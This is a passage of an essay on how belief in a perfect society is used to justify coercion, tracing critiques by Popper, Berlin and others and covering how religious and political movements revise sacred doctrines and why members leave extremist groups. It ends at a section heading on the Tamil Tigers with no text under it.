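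As it stands, the conclusion doesn't follow. Someone could accept the first four steps and still think it wrong to kill an innocent person, whatever the benefit. To rule that out, the argument needs the premise that only results matter. It also assumes that coercion would produce the perfect society.

### What Popper, Talmon and Camus added

Karl Popper argued in *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, that even a kindly Utopian planner would end up using force. He defined Utopianism as the view that rational politics must start from a blueprint of the ideal state. He argued that because science can't choose between ultimate ends, people with different blueprints disagree much as people with different religions do, and a planner who can't win over the others has to crush them.

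Building the ideal state takes a long time, and people's ideas change along the way. If the goal changes halfway, the sacrifices already made may have led in the wrong direction. Popper thought the planners would have to suppress criticism, and even stamp out the memory of competing goals, to keep people from revising the goal.

The historian Jacob Talmon, in *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1952), described how revolutionaries could coerce people while claiming to respect their will. They considered people as they would be under the right conditions and discounted what people said they wanted. Appeals to idealised preferences (what someone would want after learning more and reflecting) carry the same risk if a ruler decides what those preferences are. Irving Kristol, in his Commentary review *Two Varieties of Democracy* (1952), objected that Talmon had been taken in by the myth he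 was exposing, because he described the Jacobin regime as a dictatorship of the popular masses after showing that its elections were rigged.

In *The Rebel* (1951), Albert Camus criticised revolutionaries for judging their actions only by history's final outcome. On that view, nobody can find them guilty before the outcome is known. Camus contrasted them with Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian who was certain of his cause but did not think it excused everything. In 1905 Kaliayev held back from bombing a grand duke's carriage because there were children in it. He killed the grand duke two days later and accepted his own execution for it.

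### A million lives against ten billion

Suppose a plan would cost a million lives and, if it worked, would bring benefits worth ten billion lives. Someone who cares only about the expected total will multiply the benefit by the chance of success and subtract the cost:

| Chance of success | Expected benefit, in lives | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 10,000,000,000 | 9,999,000,000 |
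| 1 in 100 | 100,000,000 | 99,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 | −900,000 |

The plan's expected benefits outweigh its harm if its chance of success is above one in ten thousand. A planner who thought it 99% likely to fail would still approve it, because the expected benefits would be a hundred times the harm. If the perfect society had infinite value, any chance above zero would be enough. A planner could therefore have serious doubts and still order the killing, mainly because the promised benefit is so large. Some philosophers would ignore extremely small chances, but one in a hundred isn't extremely small.

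Certainty still makes a difference, because a doubter has a reason to test the plan first. Suppose the plan has a one in a hundred chance of success, and a harmless trial could reveal whether it would work. In 99 cases out of 100, the trial would save a million lives by stopping the plan, an average of 990,000 lives. A planner who is already certain of success would expect the trial to save no one. Doubters have a similar reason to keep critics alive and listen to them, since the critics may be right.

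This safeguard can also fail when the stakes are large. If delay from the trial reduced the eventual benefit by 1%, the expected loss would be 0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000,000,000 = 1,000,000 lives. The doubter would then do slightly better to skip the trial and start killing.

A more careful calculation would also include the chance that mass killing would prevent a good future that would otherwise have come about peacefully. If that chance were even one in 5,000, and that future were also worth ten billion lives, the expected loss would be two million lives. A plan with a one in 10,000 chance of success would then fail the test, though a plan with a one in 100 chance would still pass easily. The result depends on guesses about remote possibilities, usually made by the people who want to carry out the plan.

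### Would a limit on means stop it?

An absolute ban on killing innocent people rules out the plan, however many people it is meant to benefit. Such a ban is itself a sacred value, and it is hard to apply because almost any policy carries some risk of killing somebody. Many people prefer a softer rule that forbids such killing unless the stakes are enormous. That rule works well in ordinary cases, but it fails in exactly the case Berlin feared, because believers in a perfect society think the stakes are enormous.

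Popper held that no generation's misery may serve as a mere means to the happiness of later ones, however great that happiness or however many generations enjoy it. He also argued that anyone willing to sacrifice the present for the future would have to sacrifice each future period for the one after it. This second argument succeeds if the perfect society is always still to come, but a planner who expects it in twenty years can reply that the sacrifices will then stop.

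Popper also held that nobody should balance one person's misery against another's happiness. Taken literally, this rule would forbid a public festival if a worker might be badly hurt building the stage.

Popper advised fighting concrete evils, such as poverty and disease, instead of pursuing ideal goods. People agree more easily about evils, because those who suffer from them can describe what is wrong. But a revolutionary can present almost any utopia as the end of an evil, as the Bolsheviks did when they promised to end war and hunger. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who cared only about reducing misery would have reason to kill everyone painlessly. His objection shows that preventing misery can also become a limitless goal. It does not refute Popper's advice, because Popper recommended direct remedies such as hospitals and also insisted on people's rights.

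### Is pluralism just another fixed commitment?

Berlin attacked the first premise. He argued that the values most people live by are in conflict with one another, so no society could fully realise them all. Complete liberty would leave the strong free to prey on the weak, and perfect justice leaves no room for mercy. Philosophers call this view value pluralism. Berlin concluded that people must compromise, for example by trading some liberty for some equality.

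The Open University's *Two concepts of freedom* distinguishes Berlin's claim that belief in a final solution has led to atrocities from his claim that human goals can't all be reconciled. Either could be true without the other, because whether a belief is true doesn't determine whether it leads to harm.

Pluralism rules out a perfect society, but it does little to weaken the argument that large enough benefits justify coercion. A planner can admit that every society involves some loss and still think that one would be better than another by ten billion lives. Pluralism also doesn't require liberalism. If equality and liberty are both real values and no formula ranks them, someone might choose to impose equality by force. An article in Azure (2006) accordingly accused Berlin of confusing pluralism with liberalism.

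Popper admitted that he could not prove his own position. He said he chose reason because he hated violence, and that his rationalism rested on "an irrational faith in the attitude of reasonableness". He also opposed unlimited tolerance of the intolerant. Defenders of open debate therefore have a fixed commitment of their own and will sometimes use force to protect it.

Reasonableness still leaves more room to correct mistakes than certainty about a perfect society does. Popper described it as a readiness to be convinced as well as to convince, so a society that practises it keeps the critics who could point out its errors, a chance that a regime loses when it kills them. But if one religion really could save everyone from hell, a tolerant state would be making a dreadful mistake, and believers in that religion have no reason to find Popper's position neutral.

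Compromise also appeals least to the people Berlin most wanted to restrain, as the anger of absolutist settlers and refugees at hypothetical peace deals suggests. Berlin conceded that idealistic young people would find it too tame.

Berlin's other remedy requires less of believers. In his 1988 essay *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he recommended keeping a "precarious equilibrium" between groups. Maden (2023), in *Isaiah Berlin On Why the Pursuit of the Ideal is Dangerous*, takes this to mean organising society so that no person or party can seize total power and impose a utopia. As long as power stays divided, this arrangement can stop even a fanatic who has never doubted anything.

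### In defence of utopian thought

Neither Popper nor Berlin wanted people to stop imagining better societies. Popper noted that people had achieved many ideals once declared impossible. In a passage that Maden quotes, Berlin said that nothing expands the imagination as utopias do, though they can be fatal as guides to conduct. Their critics think they discouraged such imagining anyway.

In *Picture Imperfect* (2005), the historian Russell Jacoby distinguished utopians who draw up detailed blueprints from those who hope for a much better world but refuse to describe it precisely. Popper's argument about keeping the goal fixed applies mainly to the first group. Jacoby also argued that nationalism, ethnic hatred and religious conflict caused far more of the twentieth century's bloodshed than liberal critics of utopia admitted.

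The sociologist Ruth Levitas sees utopia as expressing a desire for a better way of living. In *Utopia as Method* (2013), she recommended treating pictures of a good society as proposals to debate and revise. This answers Popper's claim that people can only proclaim ideal goods and never discuss them. The boundary between reform and utopia is also less clear than he suggested, since one of his examples of a practical reform was a minimum income for everybody, which many people still call utopian.

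Some groups have tried to live perfectly without forcing anyone to join them. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect that spread in the United States from the late eighteenth century, believed Christ's second coming had already begun, and they were pacifists. At Oneida in New York, followers of John Humphrey Noyes shared their property and sexual partners from 1848, believing that people could live without sin. They criticised one another's faults in regular meetings, as Khmer Rouge cadres did, but Oneida's members could leave. In 1879, facing hostile clergy and quarrels among themselves, they gave up group marriage, and two years later they turned the community into a company.

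These groups are good evidence that certainty about the perfect life doesn't inevitably lead to violence, but they had no army or police, so they are weaker evidence about what such believers would do in power. When radical Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster in 1534, they expelled people who refused adult baptism and executed dissenters. Other Anabaptists became some of Europe's most consistent pacifists.

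### Do leaders who order mass killings reason like this?

Political scientists have also objected that leaders seldom order mass killings for the reasons Berlin gave. Benjamin Valentino's *Final Solutions* (2004) treats mass killing as a strategy that small groups of leaders adopt to achieve their most important aims and counter the threats they see as most dangerous, often after milder methods have failed. His account still leaves some room for doctrine, and its description of communist regimes is close to Berlin's progression from persuasion to terror. Valentino argues that regimes that tried to remake the countryside took so much from so many people that they met resistance, which they then used violence to break.

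Jonathan Leader Maynard (2022), in *Ideology and Mass Killing*, goes further and names Popper and Berlin among those he wants to correct. He studied Stalin's repression, the Allied bombing of German and Japanese cities, the massacres in Guatemala's civil war and the Rwandan genocide. He concludes that leaders justify mass killing mainly with familiar ideas about security, crime, duty and war, pushed to extremes. Six claims are especially important:

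- The civilians in question are a threat.
- They are guilty of serious crimes.
- They don't really belong to the community.
- Killing them is a tough and soldierly duty.
- It will bring great strategic benefits.
- There is no real alternative.

The claim about guilt resembles Berlin's fourth premise, but none of the six claims depends on the idea of a perfect society. Britain and the United States bombed cities because they expected it to help them win the war, not because they hoped to create such a society.

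Leader Maynard doesn't think circumstances alone explain the killing. In 1915 the Ottoman government feared that Armenians would side with Russia, but most did not, and other empires with similar fears about minorities did not try to annihilate them. The Ottoman leaders' beliefs about Armenians made genocide look like a sensible precaution. He also argues that an ideology can guide people who barely believe in it, because they fear the consequences of disobeying or want to advance their careers. This fits the Khmer Rouge's many half-committed cadres.

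The disagreement is partly about emphasis, since a utopian plan can create the threats that leaders then cite. Stalin saw peasants who kept their grain as enemies partly because he was determined to collectivise their farms. Leader Maynard accepts that ideas about security depend on what leaders want to secure, and he says Nazism, Stalinism and Maoism guided arguably the three most destructive regimes in history. Leaders may also talk about security because it persuades people who don't share their vision. Berlin's argument can still help explain some of the worst regimes, but he was wrong to give fear such a minor role.

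This is a problem for the remedies too. In the same 1988 essay, Berlin allowed that coercion for short-term goals might be justified if people's situation was desperate enough, and Popper insisted on the right to resist aggression. Both exceptions are reasonable, but a government planning a massacre will usually say that it faces a desperate emergency or is defending itself, and someone who had learned only to distrust promises of a perfect society might well believe it.

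Beliefs about threats are at least beliefs about facts, so evidence can contradict them. Leader Maynard thinks people's values change slowly while their beliefs about events can change quickly, which would explain how fast a society can turn violent. In principle, accurate information could reverse that change. But few people can check claims about national security for themselves. During the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar, an administrator in a village that barred Muslims said Muslims were violent, admitted he had never met one, and thanked Facebook for giving him "the true information".

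### Killing without a utopia

In Indonesia, army officers calling themselves the 30th September Movement killed six generals on 1 October 1965. The army under General Suharto blamed the Communist Party, which had about three million members, almost none of whom could have known of the plot. Army newspapers reported that communist women had mutilated the generals, although the autopsies had found no mutilation. Over the following months, soldiers and civilian militias killed between 500,000 and a million people, with encouragement and intelligence support from the United States.

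Suharto promised order and later economic growth, not a perfect society. The killers' justifications closely match Leader Maynard's list: the communists were a threat, they were guilty of a terrible crime, and the country had to destroy them before they struck again. Some of this anti-communism can fairly be called fanatical, so ideological fanaticism can produce mass killing without a vision of a perfect society.

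King Leopold II of Belgium needed even less doctrine. From 1885 to 1908 he ruled the Congo Free State as a private possession, and his agents forced villagers to collect wild rubber. They held women hostage until the men met their quotas, and soldiers shot people in villages that fell short. Officers often demanded a severed hand for each bullet, as proof that the soldiers hadn't wasted it. Some estimates put the population loss at around ten million, but nobody had taken a reliable census, and disease, hunger and falling births accounted for much of the decline.

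The Congo doesn't fit Leader Maynard's account neatly either, since the terror mainly served to extract rubber for Leopold's profit. Racism made it easier for his agents to treat Africans this way, and Leopold publicly claimed to be fighting the slave trade and spreading civilisation. Missionaries, diplomats and campaigners such as the journalist E. D. Morel exposed the abuses, and in 1908 international pressure led Belgium to take the colony from him. Before he handed it over, Leopold had most of its archives burned.

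## How do religions and ideologies change doctrines they hold sacred?

The Catholic Church has given up forms of coercion that its teachers once defended as a duty. In 1520 Pope Leo X condemned Martin Luther's claim that burning heretics was against the will of the Spirit. In 1965 a council of Catholic bishops declared that everyone has a right to religious freedom, and in 2018 Pope Francis ruled out the death penalty altogether.

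A church that claims God's guidance can't easily admit a grave mistake, because its members may then ask what else it got wrong. Revolutionary parties that claim to understand the laws of history have the same problem. Leaders of both have found several ways to change a doctrine while protecting the authority behind it.

### Redefining the act: usury

In the Middle Ages, usury meant any profit on a loan, however small. Gratian, whose twelfth-century collection of church law became standard, concluded that "whatever is demanded beyond the principal is usury". The legal historian John Noonan (1966), in *Authority, Usury and Contraception*, describes how solid this doctrine looked in 1450. In the Latin Bible, Christ seemed to command people to lend "hoping nothing thereby". Three general councils had condemned usury, and one had ordered that anyone who stubbornly denied it was a sin be punished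 as a heretic. When an archbishop of Palermo asked to waive the ban to raise ransom for captives, Pope Alexander III refused.

Trade made the ban on charging interest hard to keep. From the sixteenth century, theologians got round it by combining contracts that weren't loans. Suppose an investor puts 1,000 florins into a merchant's business as a partner and expects a profit of 100 florins a year. He gives up 30 of these to insure his capital, then exchanges the remaining 70, which are uncertain, for a guaranteed 50. He will get his 1,000 florins back plus 50 a year whatever happens, as if he had lent the money at 5%. Noonan (1999) reports in *Experience and the Development of Moral Doctrine* that popes issued a series of bulls against such devices, but that the theologians' views prevailed.

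In 1745 Pope Benedict XIV, in *Vix pervenit*, repeated that "any gain which exceeds the amount he gave is illicit and usurious". But he accepted that "other titles", meaning grounds separate from the loan itself, could justify an extra payment. From 1830 Rome told confessors not to disturb people who lent at interest. According to New Advent, a Catholic reference site, lenders no longer had to ask whether the loan had cost them anything, provided the interest was moderate. Under the 1917 code of church law, charging the legal rate was not in itself wrong unless the rate was clearly excessive.

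The Catholic Church took about seven centuries to accept interest on loans, counting from the first council's ban in 1139. Popes had the authority to decide, but they mostly ratified what merchants, bankers, governments and sympathetic theologians were already doing. According to Catholic Answers, the Holy See accepted interest in practice without ever issuing a doctrinal decree on it.

### Appealing to a deeper principle: religious freedom and the death penalty

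In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the proposition that everyone is free to adopt whichever religion they judge to be true. In the 1940s Catholic theologians still taught that an ideal state would suppress heresy. When the American Jesuit John Courtney Murray argued in 1948 that such a state need not suppress it, traditionalists attacked him, and his superiors eventually forbade him to write on the subject.

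The Second Vatican Council reversed this position in 1965 by 2,308 votes to 70. The bishops based a right to religious freedom on "the very dignity of the human person", which they said people could know from both revelation and reason. Noonan thinks the bishops' experience made such a large majority possible. Many European bishops had lived under Nazi or Soviet rule, and the American Church had flourished without a state that enforced its faith. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre, who opposed the change, said that if the new teaching was true, the old one had been false.

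The Church changed its teaching on the death penalty faster. The 1997 edition of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, allowed executions if they were "the only practicable way to defend the lives of human beings effectively". Pope Francis approved a new text in May 2018, and the Vatican's doctrine office published it that August (Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith, 2018). The new text calls the death penalty "inadmissible" because executions attack the dignity of the person. Most of Europe had already abolished executions, and John Paul II had campaigned against them in the 1990s.

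In its *Letter to the Bishops regarding the new revision of number 2267* (2018), the Congregation called the change "an authentic development of doctrine" that did not contradict earlier teaching. The letter combines two arguments that lead to different conclusions. If execution violates a dignity that nobody can lose, it was always wrong, and so were the popes who executed criminals in their own territory until 1870. If it is wrong because modern prisons can protect the public, the popes may have been right in their time, but a country without secure prisons might still be justified in executing people.

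Both changes set one sacred value against another, as did the reframing that won over some opponents of organ markets. Catholics therefore did not have to give up something sacred for mere convenience.

### New revelation: the Latter-day Saints

The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has a more direct way to change doctrine, because its members believe that its president receives revelations from God. In 1843 its founder, Joseph Smith, dictated a revelation that allowed men to take additional wives. In the 1880s the US government imprisoned hundreds of polygamists, dissolved the church as a corporation and began seizing its property. The Supreme Court upheld the seizures in May 1890.

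That September the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, advised members "to refrain from contracting any marriage forbidden by the law of the land". He later said God had shown him that the church would otherwise lose its temples and see its leaders imprisoned. At first this was mostly a concession to legal pressure, and some leaders secretly approved new plural marriages until 1904. The church now expels polygamists but has kept the 1843 revelation in its scriptures.

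The church also barred Black men from its priesthood, which nearly all other adult male members could hold. In 1949 its leaders called the ban a "direct commandment from the Lord". In June 1978, President Spencer Kimball announced a revelation opening the priesthood to "all worthy male members" regardless of race. Civil rights protesters had been targeting the church's university for a decade, and the church was about to open a temple in Brazil, where many members had African ancestry.

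In 1978 the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints announced a revelation that ended its 126-year ban on ordaining Black men to the priesthood. The apostle Bruce McConkie told church teachers to forget whatever he and earlier leaders had said in favour of the ban, because they had spoken "with a limited understanding". A church that announces a new revelation does not have to prove that its old texts always meant something else, but its members may wonder why God waited so long. In 2013 the church disavowed the racial theories that its leaders had once used to explain the ban, but did not say whether the ban itself had been a mistake.

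### Rereading a text: polygamy in Tunisia

Classical Islamic law allowed a man up to four wives. One verse of the Qur'an permits this but tells men to marry only one if they fear they can't treat several fairly. Another says husbands will never be able to treat their wives equally, however hard they try. Medieval jurists reconciled the verses by taking the first to be about money and time and the second to be about love. Modern reformers read them together as an argument for monogamy.

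When the Tunisian writer Tahar Haddad called for reforms to women's status in 1930, religious scholars denounced him and ruined his career. In August 1956, five months after independence, Habib Bourguiba's government issued a family code that stated, "Polygamy is forbidden." Bourguiba wanted to modernise the country and had great prestige as the leader of the independence movement. He presented the code as a new interpretation of Islam, but some scholars protested.

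Tunisia's government abolished polygamy by decree, although Islamic law had allowed it for well over a thousand years. Sunni Islam has no equivalent of the pope, so the government's new reading of that law bound only Tunisians. Most other Muslim-majority countries still allow polygamy, often with conditions.

### Quiet disuse

Ambrose, Jerome and Augustine, who did most to shape Western Christian morality, taught that a Christian could lawfully begin sexual intercourse only to conceive a child. According to Noonan, theologians began to attack this rule in the fifteenth century, and it was defunct by the end of the eighteenth. No pope or council announced the change. The rule was probably too demanding for most married people, and confessors and theologians gradually stopped insisting on it. The Second Vatican Council later confirmed this change when it taught that marriage does not exist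 solely for procreation.

### A communist party redefines its stage of socialism

Marxists traditionally expect a socialist society to develop into a communist one, without classes or private ownership of industry. In August 1958, at the start of the Great Leap Forward, China's leaders announced that communism was "no longer a remote future event". Famine followed. In October 1987 the Communist Party's general secretary, Zhao Ziyang, told the party congress that China was only in the "primary stage of socialism", which would last at least a century from the 1950s.

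The congress endorsed this after 29 years of painful evidence, though Deng Xiaoping had more power than any congress. The party had already introduced market reforms and needed a doctrine that permitted them. It could now describe private business as suited to China's stage of development instead of as a betrayal of Marxism. As with usury, the rule remained, but the party decided that it didn't apply to current circumstances. The party also postponed communism beyond the lifetime of nearly everyone present, which was safer than setting another date that might prove wrong.

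### Is "development" discovery or a way to avoid admitting error?

John Henry Newman, an Anglican clergyman who became a Catholic in 1845, wanted to explain how the Church could teach things that the first Christians had never stated. He compared doctrine to a living thing that grows without becoming something else, and proposed seven tests to distinguish growth from corruption:

- Preservation of type: the teaching keeps its basic character.
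- Continuity of principles: the same principles lie behind the old and new forms.
- Power of assimilation: it can absorb outside ideas without being absorbed by them.
- Logical sequence: the new teaching follows from the old, even if nobody worked it out at the time.
- Anticipation of its future: hints of it appear early on.
- Conservative action on its past: it protects earlier teaching and doesn't reverse it.
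- Chronic vigour: it lasts, while corruptions fade or fall apart.

Religious freedom passes the fifth test because around the year 300 the Christian writer Lactantius called religious persecution contrary to the law of humankind. But if the bishops had voted the other way in 1965, they could have cited Augustine, who defended using force to bring heretics back to the Church. In a tradition this old and varied, people can find early hints of almost anything. The sixth test is harder to pass, and Lefebvre in effect objected that the council had failed it.

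Ann Swaner points out in a review that Newman never considered whether the Church's moral teaching could develop. Noonan, in *A Church That Can and Cannot Change* (2005), took up that question and concluded that the Church's past teaching on slavery, usury and religious freedom had been wrong. In 1866, for example, the Vatican ruled that buying and selling slaves did not violate natural law, but in 1993 John Paul II listed slavery among acts that are always and everywhere evil.

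Cardinal Avery Dulles replied in First Things' *Development or Reversal?* that the principles had stayed the same while society changed. He wrote that popes had condemned the enslavement of particular peoples since 1435, and that John Paul II had neither defined slavery nor said he was overturning earlier teaching. John Paul II had also listed slavery alongside deportation, which Dulles thought could sometimes be justified. Dulles argued that nineteenth-century popes had rejected anticlerical liberalism, not religious freedom as Americans understood it. He also pointed out that Noonan had treated a speech about the slave trade as though it concerned slavery in general.

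Dulles is less convincing on usury. He says the Church refined its ban when capitalists began to fund commerce instead of exploiting the poor. But Ambrose had already condemned interest on loans to businessmen in the fourth century, and Benedict XIV later explicitly rejected the excuse that a borrower was rich or would invest the money.

A doctrinal change can be a real moral discovery and also a way to save face. If slavery is wrong, Catholics who came to see this learned something, whatever they called it. Describing changes as developments of doctrine probably helped too, because it let bishops vote for religious freedom without calling their predecessors persecutors.

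A church that believes it has never reversed itself also finds some lessons harder to learn, because it has less reason to ask why its critics saw a problem first. Noonan (1999) observes that outsiders, such as Quakers, anticlerical writers and persecuted minorities, did most to make the case for slaves, heretics and people facing execution. The Church's own experts responded slowly, partly because they kept to a fixed set of questions.

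### An armed movement rewrites its theology

Egypt's Gama'a al-Islamiyya, or Islamic Group, killed for its doctrine, helping to assassinate President Anwar Sadat in 1981 and fighting an insurgency in the 1990s. Its chief ideologue, Nagih Ibrahim, wrote in 1990 that the soldiers of good and evil were bound to clash violently. In July 1997 its imprisoned leaders declared a ceasefire without first making a deal with the government. Gunmen from the group killed 62 people at Luxor that November, but its violence then stopped. By 2007 the leaders had produced about 25 volumes defending their new position, including an edition of Ibrahim's book that criticised the original. Ibrahim told prisoners that jihad was "not an end by itself", and that they should abandon a means that failed.

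Ashour (2008), in *A World Without Jihad?*, compared the group with other armed Islamist movements in Egypt and Algeria, and concluded that such a change requires four conditions:

- State repression makes fighting costly.
- Leaders meet people with other views, and then argue the new position through with their own members.
- The state offers rewards, such as better prison conditions or release.
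- The leaders who support the change have real authority over their followers.

Authority seems to have made the biggest difference. Scholars from al-Azhar, the most prestigious centre of Sunni learning, had been telling the group since 1988 that Islam did not permit its violence. Mamdouh Yusuf, a former head of its military wing, recalled that members had rejected these arguments from al-Azhar but accepted them from their own leaders "because we know their history". In 2002 those leaders spent ten months touring prisons to answer members' questions. Other movements follow a similar pattern:

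| Movement | Attempts without a leader in control | Attempts with one |
|---|---|---|
| Muslim Brothers, Egypt | Failed in 1951–54 and 1964–65 | Succeeded in 1969–73 |
| Al-Jihad, Egypt | Failed in 1997, 2000 and 2004 | Mostly succeeded in 2007 |
| Islamic Salvation Army, Algeria | Failed in 1993–95 | Succeeded in 1997–2000 |
| Armed Islamic Group, Algeria | Failed | None |

The comparison is slightly circular, because the clearest sign that leaders are in control is that members obey them. Repression had mixed effects. It helped make the Islamic Group violent, and later made some commanders reluctant to accept the ceasefire for fear of looking weak. But it also made the campaign's failure obvious. One leader, Karam Zuhdi, said they had started fighting to free 2,000 prisoners and ended up with 20,000 in prison. Ashour notes that the government never executed the top leaders, so they were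 still alive to order the others to stop.

Prisoners hoping for release have good reason to say they have changed their minds, and Yusuf admitted that he first accepted the ceasefire only because it was an order. President Hosni Mubarak's fall in 2011 was a better test of whether the group had changed. No longer under the same pressure, it founded a party and won seats in parliament instead of resuming its insurgency. The party still wanted a state based on Islamic law, so the group had changed its view of violence much more than its goal.

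### The price of revision

Three well-known leaders of the Islamic Group left over the ceasefire, and one of them later announced that he and another had joined al-Qaeda. Churches that revise their doctrines also lose some of their most committed members.

Lefebvre founded the Society of Saint Pius X in 1970 to oppose the Second Vatican Council's reforms, including its new approach to other religions and the move away from the Latin Mass. He consecrated four bishops without the pope's consent in 1988, and Rome excommunicated all five men. Benedict XVI lifted the excommunications in 2009, but on 1 July 2026 the society consecrated four more bishops against the wishes of Pope Leo XIV. ABC News' *Vatican declares Society of St. Pius X in schism, excommunicates bishops* (2026) reports that the Vatican declared the society in schism the next day. The Vatican excommunicated the society's bishops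 and priests, declared the confessions and marriages they conduct invalid, and warned that formal followers also faced excommunication. The society counts 751 priests, compared with roughly 400,000 in the whole Church.

Latter-day Saints who refused to give up polygamy formed separate communities, mostly from the 1920s onward. These communities probably have tens of thousands of members, while the main church has more than 17 million. Small schisms can still do great harm to the people inside them. Warren Jeffs, the leader of the best-known group, the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, is serving a life sentence in Texas for sexually assaulting girls he had taken as wives.

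The 1978 revelation was as public as the one in 1890 but caused no comparable split. Few members had organised their family lives around excluding Black men, whereas giving up polygamy threatened thousands of households. Catholics noticed the council's reforms every Sunday because the Mass had changed. The ban on usury faded gradually, so its defenders had no single decision to rebel against.

### Why central authority can speed change or block it

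In most of these cases, the old doctrine had become a burden to keep, the tradition already contained a text or principle that could justify a new doctrine, and someone believers trusted endorsed the change. Hardship alone was not enough, since the Latter-day Saints endured years of prosecutions before they gave way. These are mainly cases in which doctrine changed, so they don't show how often similar pressure fails to change it.

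A central authority can act quickly once it is persuaded. Pope Francis asked for a new text on the death penalty in October 2017 and approved one seven months later. But one office, or even one person in it, can hold up a change that many believers want. In 1969, Hugh Brown, a senior Latter-day Saint leader, tried to end the ban on Black priests. He failed because another leader, Harold Lee, would not agree, and the ban lasted nine more years.

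Where authority is decentralised, some branches can change a doctrine early while others keep it. Quakers in Philadelphia barred their members from owning slaves in 1776. Baptists in the American South broke with northern Baptists in 1845 so that slaveholders could serve as missionaries, and their convention did not apologise for defending slavery until 1995.

In a centralised church, doctrinal change depends heavily on who holds office. Murray's superiors silenced him in the 1950s, while Pius XII was pope. The next pope, John XXIII, called the council, and Murray helped draft its declaration on religious freedom.

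## Do people who leave extremist movements change their minds?

Ordinary members can seldom change a movement's doctrine, but they can sometimes leave. Disengagement means no longer taking part in an extremist movement or its violence, while deradicalization means giving up the beliefs that supported the violence. Between 2006 and 2008, the psychologist John Horgan interviewed former members of more than a dozen radical and extremist movements. Horgan (2008) reports in *Deradicalization or Disengagement?* that almost all of them had disengaged, but none had deradicalized.

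Horgan and the Norwegian researcher Tore Bjørgo insist on the distinction because governments were claiming to deradicalize prisoners when most of their programmes only discouraged violence. Some programmes released prisoners who only appeared to have changed their attitudes. Italy reduced the sentences of Red Brigades members who testified against their comrades, which they could do without changing their political beliefs. People who leave with their beliefs intact may also come back, as some of Horgan's interviewees did. Disengagement can also be partial. A bomber who marries may take a safer role, such as digging the hole for a bomb that someone else will plant.

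Kruglanski and colleagues (2014), in *Processes of Radicalization and Deradicalization*, see disengagement and deradicalization as more closely linked. They would not count the man digging holes as disengaged. They also count people as at least partly deradicalized if they decide that violence is wrong, useless or no longer right for them personally. One of their examples is a former member of the Basque separatist group ETA, who said "my way of thinking about the armed struggle hasn't changed in the least". He had given the group three years and felt he had done his share. It seems a stretch to call him deradicalized, and Horgan's narrower definition is more useful for finding out whether people revise their beliefs.

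### How one woman left the neo-Nazis

Horgan, Altier and colleagues interviewed an American they call Sarah, whose story Jarrett (2016) retells in *One woman's deradicalisation*. She was an alienated teenager with alcoholic, racist parents when she fell in with skinheads at high school. Neo-Nazism gave her a sense of purpose and belonging. She read its literature mainly to impress other members, and says ideology played only a small part in her involvement.

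Her doubts began early, partly because she was breaking the movement's rules, for instance by dating a Hispanic man. They grew in 1995, when a right-wing extremist bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City and she saw a picture of an infant victim. But she responded by drinking more, taking drugs and becoming more involved in the movement. The group still gave her protection and a feeling of worth, and she lacked the resources to leave.

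Police then arrested her for an armed robbery she had carried out with her boyfriend, a key figure in the group. In prison she made friends with Black women, who accepted her despite her racist tattoos. She took a degree and taught other prisoners to read. She still had racist thoughts after her release and trained herself to challenge them, which she compares to "breaking a bad habit". She now speaks to young people about violence and racism.

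People who leave often become disillusioned with the group first, then find the burdens of membership harder to bear, then form a relationship with someone outside, and change their beliefs last, if at all. Sarah's story mostly fits this order, though it took an arrest to get her out. Horgan and colleagues conclude that deradicalization may follow a person's exit instead of causing it. The University of Oslo's *Pathways Out of Violent Right-Wing Extremism* reports from interviews with other former right-wing extremists that time away and physical distance also helped people leave, even without prison.

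Sarah was never a devoted believer, so her beliefs may have been easier to change than most. Her public role also gives her an incentive to tell a story of complete conversion. *Assessing the impact of public disengagement from the extreme right on deradicalization* (Mattsson and Johansson, 2020) quotes the researcher Daniel Koehler's warning that counselling others as a former extremist eventually becomes a barrier to building a new life.

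### Push and pull factors

Researchers divide the reasons for leaving into push factors (bad experiences inside the group) and pull factors (attractions outside it, such as a job, a marriage or an amnesty). To find out which matter more, Altier, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Why they leave*, analysed 87 autobiographies by people who had belonged to terrorist groups. The books were published in English between 1912 and 2011 and described 170 occasions when someone stopped taking part, whether by choice or not.

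Push factors played a large role more often than pull factors. The authors of these memoirs most often blamed four things:

- disillusionment with the group's strategy or actions
- disagreements with leaders or other members
- dissatisfaction with their daily tasks
- burnout

Loss of faith in the ideology played a role in 29% of decisions to leave, according to Peace Science Digest's *Reasons for Leaving Terrorist Organizations*. Fear of becoming a victim of violence was among the least common reasons. People who were less committed to the ideology when they left were more likely to mention pull factors, such as meeting someone or finding a job, but these may have weakened their commitment in the first place.

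People who publish memoirs in English are not typical militants, and they have reputations to protect. Saying that their leaders betrayed the cause is more flattering than saying the cause was mistaken, so 29% could be too low. However, other evidence is consistent with the memoirs. According to Peace Science Digest, people who left Jemaah Islamiyah, the Indonesian group behind the 2002 Bali bombings, criticised their leaders' mistakes and choice of targets but generally did not question the ideology.

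A list of reasons doesn't explain why one disillusioned member leaves and another stays. Altier, Thoroughgood and Horgan (2014), in *Turning away from terrorism*, borrow a model that the psychologist Caryl Rusbult developed to explain why people stay in relationships:

commitment = satisfaction − alternatives + investments

Satisfaction is the net reward of membership (its rewards minus its drawbacks) minus the net reward the person expected. Investments are whatever a person would lose by leaving, such as friendships and years of effort. Suppose a member expected a net reward of 4 and gets 1, so satisfaction is −3. If the alternatives are worth 2 and the investments 7, commitment is −3 − 2 + 7 = 2. If we assume that members stay whenever commitment is positive, this member stays despite being unhappy. If new friends and a qualification then raise the alternatives to 6, commitment falls to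 −2 and the member leaves, with no change in belief.

These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure a militant's investments so precisely. But the model has done well in research on relationships, jobs and hobbies. In a meta-analysis of 52 studies, it explained more than two-thirds of the variation in people's commitment.

### Rehabilitating the Tamil Tigers

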